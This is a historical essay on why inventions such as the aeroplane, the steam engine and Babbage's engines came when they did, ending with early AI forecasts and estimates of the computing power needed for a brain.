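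Figures that Wright and Wright, in *The Early History of the Airplane*, give for their first powered machine allow a rough estimate of how light an engine had to be:

1. The aeroplane weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. Its longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet in 59 seconds against a 20-mile-an-hour wind, so its speed through the air was about 44 feet a second.
2. Power is force multiplied by speed. If the air had held the machine back with a force equal to its whole weight, it would have needed 750 × 44 = 33,000 foot-pounds a second, or 60 horsepower.
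3. The engine produced about 12 horsepower, and the propellers turned 66 per cent of that into useful work, or about 8 horsepower. The drag was therefore between a seventh and an eighth of the weight.
4. If the engine can take up a quarter of the total weight, it can weigh 750 ÷ 4 ÷ 12, or about 16 pounds for each horsepower.

An airplane with poorer wings or propellers needs an engine that weighs less per horsepower. The Wrights estimated that their propellers were about a third more efficient than earlier ones. With the earlier propellers, their engine could have weighed at most 12 pounds per horsepower.

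The first steam designs had too little power for their weight. In 1842 the English inventor William Henson patented a steam-driven passenger aeroplane that would have weighed about 3,000 pounds, with an engine of 25 to 30 horsepower. At the Wrights' weight per horsepower, 30 horsepower can carry less than 1,900 pounds. Henson and a colleague built a 20-foot model, which could not stay in the air. In 1874 a steam monoplane by the Frenchman Félix du Temple took off down a slope with a man on board but, according to Flying's *A Steam-Powered Airplane, Anyone?*, kept descending. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, recalled in *Artificial and Natural Flight* that when he first tried to design a flying machine, "the engine was always too heavy".

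By the 1890s steam engineers had largely solved this problem. The French engineer Clément Ader built an engine that weighed about 7 pounds per horsepower, and in 1890 it lifted him a few inches off the ground for about 50 metres. Maxim's giant machine of 1894 had two engines that together produced about 360 horsepower and weighed less than 2 pounds per horsepower, though the boiler and water added several times as much. He ran it along a railway track with guard rails above the wheels to hold it down, and it pushed up hard enough to break one of them.

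Neither machine could fly in any useful sense. Ader's next one, funded by the French government, failed, and Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, according to Wright and Wright. The astronomer Samuel Langley had visited Maxim's workshop and admired the engineering. But in Langley and Manly (1911), *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight*, he wrote, without naming anyone, that lifting against an overhead track did not prove real flight, because the track kept the machine level and at the right angle.

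### Langley's steam models

Langley, Secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had begun by measuring how much power flight takes. From 1887 he whirled flat plates through the air on a large steam-driven turntable near Pittsburgh. He concluded that one horsepower could hold up over 200 pounds at a little more than 60 feet a second. This implies a drag of about a twentieth of the weight, a much lower ratio than the Wrights' whole aeroplane later achieved. He explained that the figure applied to bare plates in perfectly level flight. A real machine would lose half to three-quarters of its engine's power to the propellers and transmission, and more to bracing wires. Even so, he thought he could get an engine weighing about 10 pounds per horsepower, which would be enough.

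In 1891 he wrote that the real obstacles lay in seemingly secondary matters, such as guiding the machine and bringing it down safely. He said this art was less advanced than the study of steam had been "before the time of Newcomen", who built the first practical steam engine with a piston.

His experience with models supported his view. He tried more than 30 driven by twisted rubber, but they flew for only a few seconds. By his figures, 20 pounds of rubber and frame could supply one horsepower for less than six seconds, while a steam engine and fuel of the same weight could supply it for hours if the steam could be condensed and the water reused. His first steam model, which he never tried to fly, was supposed to weigh 25 pounds but weighed closer to 50 and had half the expected power.

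By the end of 1894 Langley had models that seemed to have much more power than level flight required, but they still would not fly properly. A model would dive into the river under full power in one launch, then in the next, with everything apparently the same, climb until its wings stood at 60 degrees and slide backwards into the water. He eventually found that the air was bending the wings out of shape. To measure the effect, his team turned the models upside down and spread sand on the wings until the sand weighed as much as the machine. Strengthening the wings without making them too heavy took more than a year.

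On 6 May 1896 one of the models, weighing about 25 pounds, finally made two good flights from a houseboat on the Potomac. Monash University gives the distances as 1,005 and 700 metres, at about 25 miles an hour. The longer flight lasted about a minute and a half. According to Langley and Manly, no such machine had stayed up for half a minute before.

The War Department then gave Langley $50,000 to build a version that could carry a man. His assistant Charles Manly built a 52-horsepower petrol engine for it. With its radiator, cooling water and flywheels, the engine weighed 207 pounds, or 4 pounds per horsepower. Manly tried to fly the machine himself on 7 October and 8 December 1903, but both times it fell into the river straight from the catapult. He blamed the launching gear and others have blamed a weak frame, but nobody has blamed the engine.

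### The control problem

Nine days after Manly's second crash, the Wrights flew with a much worse engine. *1903 Engine*, a page on a website about the brothers, puts it at 12 horsepower and 180 pounds, or 15 pounds per horsepower. Museums Victoria gives a little over 11 horsepower and 140 pounds, or about 13 pounds per horsepower. By either estimate, the engine only narrowly met the limit worked out above.

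| Engine | Type | Pounds per horsepower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ader, 1890 | steam | about 7 | hopped about 50 metres |
| Maxim, 1894 | steam | under 2, without boiler or water | pushed up against its guard rails |
| Manly, 1903 | petrol | 4 | fell into the river twice |
| Wright brothers, 1903 | petrol | 13 to 15 | flew under control |
| Besler brothers, 1933 | steam | 3 to 6 | flew under control |

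The weights in the table cover different sets of parts, so only large differences are meaningful. But the first engine to power a controlled flight was the heaviest of those listed for its power.

The Wrights divided the field into two schools. Langley and Maxim concentrated on power, and others, such as the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, on learning to glide. The brothers preferred the second, partly because they disliked seeing people put expensive machinery on wings that "no one knew how to manage". In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture he gave in September 1901, Wilbur Wright listed three classes of difficulty: the wings, the power, and balancing and steering in flight. He considered the first two partly solved. Hobbs's *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* quotes him as saying that several builders had already made motors of 9 pounds per horsepower, half the maximum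 he could accept.

Most earlier designers had tried to make an aeroplane balance itself, for example by setting the wings in a shallow V. The Wright brothers found that this worked in calm air but made the machine rock in a wind. Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body, and a gust killed him in 1896. His method could not work for a large machine, because the disturbing forces grow with the size of the wings while the pilot's weight stays the same. The Wrights made the wings themselves twist, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The wind then supplied the correcting force, which also grew with the size of the wings.

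The Wright brothers learned from their first gliders that wings were not as well understood as Wilbur had said. The 1900 and 1901 gliders lifted far less than the published tables of air pressure predicted. Recognised authorities disagreed by 50 per cent even on the force of a wind blowing squarely against a flat plate. The brothers therefore built two testing machines and measured nearly 50 small wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. They doubted one result, that the pressure on a square plate was greater at 30 degrees than at 45, because it seemed so odd. To check it, they made a weather vane from two plates set at an angle. If the result was right, the vane would point to one side of the wind, and it did.

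The twisting wings also had a fault. The side with the steeper angle met more resistance and slowed down, so the glider could swing the wrong way and drop that wing. The Wrights fixed this with a movable rudder that worked together with the twist. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, some in winds of 36 miles an hour.

The Wright brothers left the engine until last. Hobbs says they asked manufacturers for one, but started building their own just before Christmas 1902 without waiting for the replies to lead anywhere. It first ran about seven weeks later, on 12 February 1903. Two bicycle makers and a mechanic could do this because others had spent the previous 25 years developing the petrol engine and making aluminium cheap. The same kind of engine was already driving airships. Octave Chanute's 1904 survey, reproduced by Today in Science History, describes how the Brazilian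 Alberto Santos-Dumont used one in 1901 to fly a balloon three and a half miles and back in half an hour.

Culick calls control about all three axes (pitch, roll and turn) the Wrights' greatest technical achievement. It needed no new material or source of power. Cayley's generation could build gliders of wood, wire and cloth, and the brothers' twisting wings would have worked as well in 1850 as in 1900. The aeroplane therefore had to wait for an engine, which depended on progress in other industries, and for a skill that somebody could have started to learn much earlier. People had less reason to learn it while they had no engine. The skill was still incomplete after 1903. The Wrights' 1904 machine sometimes rolled over while circling, whatever the pilot did, and they did not fully cure the fault until 1905.

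### Newcomb's objections

Simon Newcomb, the astronomer whom Clarke accused of a failure of nerve, made a mainly geometrical argument in *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901). Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. He concluded that the first machine to succeed would be the smallest, "the handiwork of a watchmaker", and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying even one man would take "some new metal or some new force".

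The geometry is right, and the Wrights had seen its effect as boys, when the larger copies they built of a toy helicopter flew worse. But it does not set a firm limit, because a wing's lift rises with the square of its speed. The doubled machine therefore needs to fly only √2, or 1.41, times as fast. Since power is proportional to weight times speed, it needs 8 × 1.41, or about 11, times the power, which is 41 per cent more for each pound. On this rule, enlarging Langley's 25-pound model to the 750 pounds of the Wrights' aeroplane would raise the power needed per pound by about three-quarters, and engines were improving by more than that.

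Langley and Newcomb both worked in Washington. Langley's model was also much heavier than an insect, and it had flown more than half a mile five years before Newcomb wrote.

Newcomb had in mind a metal that, in a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Such a sheet of aluminium weighs 1.08 tonnes, so metallurgists had already come close on weight. No metal that thin would be stiff enough, but an aeroplane doesn't need one. The Wrights stretched cloth over a wooden frame and braced it with wire.

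In a second article, on 22 October 1903, Newcomb asked how a pilot would stop an aeroplane that moved at several hundred feet a second and was held up by its speed alone. Once it slowed, it would begin to fall, and he did not think any inventor had shown, even on paper, how to land it safely. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the passage. The Wrights flew at about 44 feet a second, and each of their glides a year earlier had ended with a landing. The glides also counted against his 1901 claim that any engine failure would be fatal, since an aeroplane without power becomes a glider.

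The press repeated the cube argument, as in a Utah newspaper's *The Prospects for Flying*. Newcomb's 1906 collection, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, ends with an essay that has the same title as the 1903 article. By then the Wrights had flown for more than half an hour at a time, though few people knew or believed it. In 1911 a pilot named Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's verdict to argue that Newcomb had been wrong.

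Newcomb made one good point about arguing from precedent. He expected readers to cite experts who had wrongly called things impossible, and he answered that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference. People had tried for thousands of years to square the circle before mathematicians proved it impossible. Congress had recently sent a party to Texas to make rain with dynamite, and the scientists who had called the idea absurd were right. Newcomb could have applied the same caution to his own argument, since he had only an estimate about flight, not a proof, and he had not checked it against the machines that people had already built.

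### A steam aeroplane, thirty years late

On 12 April 1933 William Besler took off from Oakland, California, in a steam-powered Travel Air biplane. Time's *Flight by Steam* reported that it circled the airport at 1,000 feet for about 15 minutes. All-Aero's *Besler Steam Engine* (2024) calls this the world's first piloted flight under steam power. That is fair if we exclude Ader's hop and the steam airship that flew over Paris in 1852. Sources differ on the engine's power and weight. All-Aero gives both 90 horsepower at 500 pounds and 150 horsepower at 650 pounds, while Flying gives 150 horsepower at about 500 pounds.

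According to Scientific American's *A Steam Driven Airplane* (1933), the engine's burner heated about 500 feet of coiled tubing to turn water into steam at 950 pounds per square inch. The steam drove two cylinders and then passed through two condensers, which turned it back into water for the boiler. The engine had come from a car, and the aeroplane was 300 pounds overweight. In *A Steam Powerplant for an Airplane Equipped with Boundary-Layer Control* (Besler and Whitlock, 1954), Besler recalled that people in the air could talk to people on the ground 300 feet below. The pilot could also put the engine into reverse in about a second, allowing very short landings.

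Steam could power an aeroplane, and on weight alone the engines of the 1890s might have done it if anyone had known how to fly. But by 1933 a good petrol aircraft engine weighed less than 2 pounds per horsepower and needed no boiler or condenser. George Lewis of the US government's aviation research committee wrote that year that experiments with steam had only partly succeeded because condensing the water took heavy equipment. In 1954, two years after jet airliners entered service, Besler and Whitlock proposed a 200-horsepower steam plant weighing 2.16 pounds per horsepower, and admitted that it would burn more fuel than a petrol engine. A feasible idea can therefore go unused if a rival does the same job first and everyone improves the rival instead.

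### Hero's ball and Newcomen's engine

In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball mounted on pivots above a cauldron. Steam entered the ball through one pivot and escaped through two bent pipes, and the jets spun the ball. Because of this device, people sometimes say that the ancient Greeks had the steam engine and failed to use it.

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built his engine near Dudley in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. It worked in a quite different way:

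1. Steam at about the pressure of the atmosphere filled a tall cylinder beneath a piston.
2. A spray of cold water condensed the steam, which left a partial vacuum.
3. The weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam lifted the pump rods at its other end.
4. Fresh steam entered, the weight of the rods pulled the piston back up, and the cycle began again.

The engine produced about five and a half horsepower, making about 12 strokes a minute and raising 10 gallons of water 153 feet with each.

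Hero's ball was less efficient than Newcomen's early engines, but not hopelessly so. If the steam leaves at 300 metres a second and the ball, a foot across, turns 1,500 times a minute, the pipes move at about 24 metres a second. They then capture about 15 per cent of the energy in the jets, or about a quarter of one per cent of the heat in the steam. Newcomen's early engines captured about half of one per cent of the heat in their coal. But a mine pump needs a force of about a ton, which Newcomen's piston could supply, while the ball spun fast with hardly any force.

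Newcomen's engine also depended on things that Hero did not have. It used atmospheric pressure, which Evangelista Torricelli demonstrated in the 1640s, and Denis Papin had moved a piston by condensing steam in a small cylinder in 1690. Foundries could cast a brass cylinder nearly two feet wide, and the piston did not have to fit it perfectly because a leather seal with water on top kept the air out. Coal owners had flooded mines with plenty of cheap fuel beside them. Hero and Newcomen both knew that boiling water can move things. A forecaster who treats that knowledge as the invention of the steam engine will date the invention some 1,600 years too early, and will conclude that inventions ready for use can lie unused for much longer than they usually do.

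### How long inventions usually wait

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, has collected inventions that seem to have come late, such as the bicycle. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, published by The Roots of Progress, he argues that a delay needs explaining only if it was abnormally long. He thinks the delay should be measured from when the invention was technically possible and had a market.

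Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, made a more systematic attempt in 2026. He had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, judge how much earlier each of 190 inventions could have been built given the knowledge and parts of the time. Claude gave dates for 166 of them, and by its estimates most had waited a fairly short time. Inventions that were held back more often lacked a technology than the science. Spaceflight fits that pattern, since the rocket equation was available more than a century before a rocket that could reach orbit.

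The economist Alex Tabarrok finds the result reassuring. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), he gives the example of the aeroplane. A sufficiently light engine appeared around 1880, so powered flight first became feasible in the late 1880s, and the Wrights flew only a little later. He adds that a close look at an apparently late invention often shows that it needed something else to come first.

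The aeroplane also shows how much the earliest possible date depends on judgement. The engine was ready by the late 1880s, but flying then would also have required someone who had learned control by gliding, and no one had. If we assume people could have learned that skill at any time, the wait was about 15 years, but if we count it as a missing technology, the earliest date moves closer to 1903 and there was almost no wait.

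Claude, the AI model used as the judge, may have treated the last step before an invention as essential when another route would have worked. It had read the history it was judging, and histories of an invention tend to focus on the steps just before it. A human historian has the same weakness, but a panel of historians would at least disagree in ways a reader could see.

The list also has survivorship bias. It contains only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it can't show what share of ideas succeed. It also understates how long inventions wait, especially those that became possible recently. Something that first became possible in 1990 could appear on a list made in 2026 only if it waited 36 years or less, so an invention that will take a century is still missing.

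### Inventions made more than once

If inventions come soon after their parts do, several people should often make the same one at about the same time, and they do. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace developed the theory of natural selection separately. In their 1922 article "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a culture has the necessary elements and enough able people, the invention will follow, whoever those people are.

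In 1961 Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and the rest more. Many people who seemed to be sole discoverers turn out to have had forgotten rivals, and others had rivals who stopped work when they heard of the discovery.

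These counts are good evidence that inventions do not depend on one irreplaceable person, but weaker evidence that any particular invention was bound to come when it did. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made the point in 1963 with a thousand apples and a thousand blindfolded pickers, each of whom reaches for one apple at random. The chance that nobody touches a given apple is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37 per cent. On average, about 368 apples are touched by nobody, 368 by one picker and 264 by two or more. About 184 of those 264 are touched by two pickers and 61 by three, which is close to Merton's figures. Even with this much duplication, people could still overlook a third of the inventions that were ready to be found. Later attempts will find most of them eventually, but no one can say when.

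Price's model also assumes that every apple is a real discovery. Lists of multiple discoveries contain only things that turned out to work, so we can't use them to judge whether a new proposal will. Many people independently designed perpetual-motion machines, for example, and none of the machines worked.

The aeroplane gives some support to Ogburn and Thomas. University of Houston's *Ahead of its Time* describes the journal *Flying*, which began in January 1901, almost three years before anyone flew, as a sign of growing interest in the problem. Santos-Dumont flew an aeroplane of his own design in Paris in 1906. In August 1907, according to Langley and Manly, a French aviator flew nearly 500 feet in a machine of essentially Langley's design. Without the Wrights, people would probably have been flying within a few years. They might have flown badly for some time, since European pilots who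 saw Wilbur's demonstrations in 1908 were astonished at how well he could turn.

The best-known phrase for this idea comes from Charles Fort, an American writer who collected reports of strange events. In *Lo!* (1931) he compared inventions to blossoms and said that a society cannot discover the use of steam engines "until comes steam-engine-time". The phrase fits Hero, who was too early, and Newcomen, who was not, but it is circular as a forecasting rule, because Fort's only sign that the time has come is that someone has built the engine. A forecaster has to name the missing parts beforehand and check whether they exist. Langley came close to doing this in 1891, twelve years before the Wrights flew, when he wrote that engines were good enough for flight but the art of guiding a machine was not.

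## From 1950s computers to present-day AI

Identifying what an early technology lacked is difficult even in hindsight. Clarke (1962), in *Hazards of Prophecy*, concluded that Charles Babbage had been born a hundred years too soon, but the Science Museum's working Difference Engine suggests that imprecise workshops were not what stopped him.

### Babbage's engines

Clarke confused two machines. The government's £17,000 paid for Difference Engine No. 1, a calculator that could do only one kind of job. By 1834, after work on that machine had stopped, Babbage had conceived the Analytical Engine, which would have been programmed with punched cards. He kept revising its design until he died in 1871, but the museum curator Doron Swade writes in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* that Babbage never seriously tried to build it at full size.

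A difference engine produces mathematical tables by addition alone. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences increase by 2 each time. The next difference is therefore 7 + 2 = 9, and the next square is 16 + 9 = 25. Seventh powers need seven columns of differences instead of two, but the work is still only addition, so gear wheels can do it.

In 1833 Babbage fell out with his engineer, Joseph Clement, over the cost of moving the workshop, and the project collapsed. Clement had made about 12,000 of the 25,000 parts and assembled about 2,000 of them into a small working section, which still runs perfectly. The project had cost £17,470 in total, at a time when a new steam locomotive cost £784.

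Swade led the museum's attempt to build Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler machine that Babbage designed in the late 1840s. His colleagues measured Clement's surviving parts and found that he could repeat a part to within two thousandths of an inch. They used modern machine tools but kept to the precision he could have achieved. In Babbage's drawings, the mechanism for carrying a ten to the next column would not have worked, and nothing locked the wheels after the operator had set the starting numbers. The team corrected these mistakes using only devices that Babbage could have used. On 29 November 1991 the machine, which had cost just under £300,000, calculated the first 100 seventh powers without error. The team finished the printer in 2002. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that achievable precision did not limit Babbage, and that politics, money and personalities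 hindered him as much as technology did.

Even the parts from computer-controlled machines needed adjusting by hand, so the work would have been slow and expensive for Babbage's builders. But in 1843 Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, completed a smaller difference engine, using simple tools and a wooden frame. So a difference engine was feasible in Babbage's lifetime, but his lacked money and good management. The Analytical Engine lacked these and a settled design. Nobody has built one, so the museum's success is only indirect evidence that it would have worked.

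Clarke was right that gears were too slow. Babbage hoped the Analytical Engine would do about one addition a second, while the IBM 704, a large electronic computer of 1954, could do about 12,000. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, later pointed out that the Analytical Engine could have imitated any other digital machine with enough storage and speed.

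### What the pioneers predicted

In 1950 Turing thought that the main thing computers still needed to imitate a person convincingly was a program. He guessed that they would also need about a billion bits (125 megabytes) of storage, when the Manchester computer had about 170,000. He did not think they needed to be any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

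Turing based his forecast on an imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with that much storage would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The machine therefore has to fool at least 30 per cent of questioners. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reverses the figure, giving the machine a 70 per cent chance of fooling them.

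By 2000 an ordinary home computer had the storage Turing thought necessary, but no program came close to passing his test. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, though many researchers thought the disguise excused too many bad answers. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported a much clearer result in 2025, about seventy-five years after Turing's prediction instead of the fifty he expected. In five-minute games, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, whose size is public, 56 per cent of the time. Llama has 405 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times Turing's estimate, although a smaller program might also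 pass.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) named the field in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted ten people to spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and expected "a significant advance" on at least one. Like Turing, they thought writing programs was a bigger obstacle than machine capacity, although Brooks notes that no computer of the time had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory. The 1956 meeting brought the field's founders together but produced no such advance. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early AI forecasts for a grant-making organisation, McCarthy said fifty years later that AI had been harder than they thought.

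Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, set bolder deadlines. Simon announced them in a talk on 14 November 1957, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He cautioned that very few programs of this kind had succeeded so far, but listed one that told the letter A from the letter O, one that played checkers fairly well and one that composed music. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces his four predictions for the next ten years.

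| Predicted for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Almost 30 years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | 29 years late if a proof of 1996 counts, and 59 years late if it does not |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Not by 1967, and critics have not agreed on a date since |
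| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about such programs | Has not happened, though computer models are now common |

The theorem is hard to score because Simon did not say how important it had to be. The early candidate concerns Boolean algebra, the rules for combining statements with "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins suggested that three short equations were enough to produce all the rules, but nobody could prove it. According to *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996), Steve Winker showed in the early 1980s that it was enough to prove that two elements C and D exist for which "not (C or D)" equals "not C". McCune's program EQP started from the assumption that no such elements exist and searched for a contradiction. It found one on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on a single processor. A second program then rebuilt the proof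 in detail, and a third, simple enough for people to inspect, checked it.

The Robbins theorem was new, but few mathematicians needed it. The Navier–Stokes problem is clearly important, since it concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved it in 88 hours, or about a century of combined working time. They proved that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite, and a computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. People posed the question in both cases, so someone who defines "discover" strictly could still object to calling either result a discovery. But EQP had to confirm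 a conjecture after a person had reduced it to one step, whereas OpenAI's agents settled a question whose answer could have been yes or no.

Simon never gave up his predictions. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is generous, because his predictions included a ten-year deadline.

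Herbert Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *Herbert A. Simon*, a page on AGIRecord, an online list of failed predictions, dates it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser traces it to a 1960 essay. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and the forecast failed badly either way. The rest of the essay was more careful. Simon expected people to keep their greatest relative advantage in work on rough ground, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) finds that the essay's predictions held up remarkably well. In December 2026, robots still cannot do much of the physical work that Simon expected people to keep.

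Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, was more cautious. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Marvin Minsky thought it was still possible that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait. I. J. Good, a mathematician who expected machines to design better machines, guessed in 1962 that this would begin in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it.

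In the earliest survey that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50 years. The largest group gave the best answer, since few people would say that computers had reached that level 50 years later, in 2022.

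### The argument over the delay

By the early 1970s the first forecasts had missed their deadlines, and funders wanted to know why. Brian Flowers, head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill for a review, as McCarthy recounts in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill described his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

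Lighthill sorted the work into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, C was the use of computers to study the brain, and B was the attempt to connect the two, mainly by building robots. According to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Lighthill report*, he judged B a failure and expected that within 25 years researchers would abandon it, A would become ordinary engineering, and C would join psychology and neurobiology. He found robots that combined common sense with hand-eye coordination entirely disappointing, and said chess programs were no better than human amateurs. According to a standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, the British government used the report to justify ending support for AI at all but two universities.

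Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that a program has to search. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. A program that tries every move must examine 35⁴ (about 1.5 million) positions to look four moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. Looking eight moves ahead takes 35⁸, or more than two trillion. A machine a million times faster can therefore search only about four moves further. Skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move can roughly double the depth, but the number of positions still grows exponentially.

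The mathematics was right, but it did not justify Lighthill's forecast. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 24 years later, within his 25-year period, largely by examining some 200 million positions a second. In chess, looking a few more moves ahead was enough. Robotics also survived, although a robot with ordinary common sense took far longer than its builders had hoped.

Hans Moravec, a student of McCarthy's who was trying to make a robot see, thought the trouble lay in the machines. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that an underpowered computer made AI as hard as an underpowered engine had made flight, and cited Langley's steam aircraft. He estimated the shortfall as follows:

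1. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation on a whole image, such as finding edges.
2. The eye handles about ten images a second, so vision takes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 of these operations a second.
3. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one of them on an image of a million dots.
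4. The computer was therefore 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times too slow.
5. A program may not need every operation on every part of every picture. Moravec allowed a factor of ten for this, which left a gap of more than 100,000.

Moravec (1978) added in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a later version of the essay, that his colleagues had kept quiet about the problem, partly because admitting it might cost them their funding.

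McCarthy disagreed with Moravec in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and that the ideas of the time might fail even on machines a billion times more powerful. He allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power. Moravec had said that brute-force solutions were already known for most AI problems, which McCarthy called "simply false". McCarthy argued that if Moravec knew how to make a computer see by brute force, he could have demonstrated it slowly on one picture. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

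This is a good objection, and a neural network from 2012 shows how far it goes. AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks. It needs about 1.4 billion operations to classify a picture. A computer of the 1970s doing a million operations a second could have managed that in about 25 minutes, if it had read the network from disk or tape a piece at a time. So McCarthy was right that a slow machine can run a good method. But AlexNet learned its method from 1.2 million pictures, going through them about 90 times and doing roughly three times as much work on each as it takes to classify one:

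1.4 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

At a million operations a second, this would have taken more than 14,000 years. Moravec was right that the machines were far too weak, at least for methods that learn from examples.

### A brain's worth of computing

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his estimate for the whole brain rose from a trillion (10¹²) operations a second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s, after a more careful comparison with the retina, and to 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, after he scaled up by volume instead of by the number of neurons. For decades AI researchers worked on machines that did only about a million operations a second, which progress in electronics had made much cheaper but not faster.

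Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) estimates that the largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 946 megawatts of power for its computers. If each chip and the equipment around it use 1.9 kilowatts, the site can run about 500,000 chips. If each chip does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they could do 1.25 × 10²¹ operations a second. The table assumes 40 per cent of this peak rate, because training usually runs well below it.

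| Machine | Operations a second | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical Engine, as Babbage hoped | 1 | 100 trillion times too slow |
| IBM 704, 1954 | 12,000 | 8 billion times too slow |
| Typical AI laboratory computer, 1970s and 1980s | 1 million | 100 million times too slow |
| Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers, 2004 | 10 trillion | 10 times too slow |
| Colossus 2 during training, 2026 | 5 × 10²⁰ | equal to 5 million brains |

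A training run that used the whole site for 100 days would take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. On Moravec's figure, a human brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first 30 years, so the run would match the total for more than 40,000 brains over that period. An IBM 704 would need about 10¹⁶ years to do the same run, close to a million times the age of the universe.

Minsky's hope for the 704 was probably unrealistic, even leaving out the computation needed for training. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, does about 16 billion operations to produce each word or part of a word, and these would have taken the 704 about 15 days. Nobody has found a far more efficient program, although one has not been proved impossible.

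Moravec's forecasts have a mixed record. In 1976 he thought people could close the gap in ten years, and by the end of the decade he thought it would take about 20 years with a very large effort. In the 1990s he forecast that a $1,000 computer would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second by about 2030, which looks close to right. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2025 for $2,000, can do about that many.

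But hardware alone was not enough. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, and nothing like human-level intelligence followed. Moravec's estimate also covers only the computation needed to run a brain, not the computation needed to find the right program, which can be far larger, judging by AlexNet's numbers.

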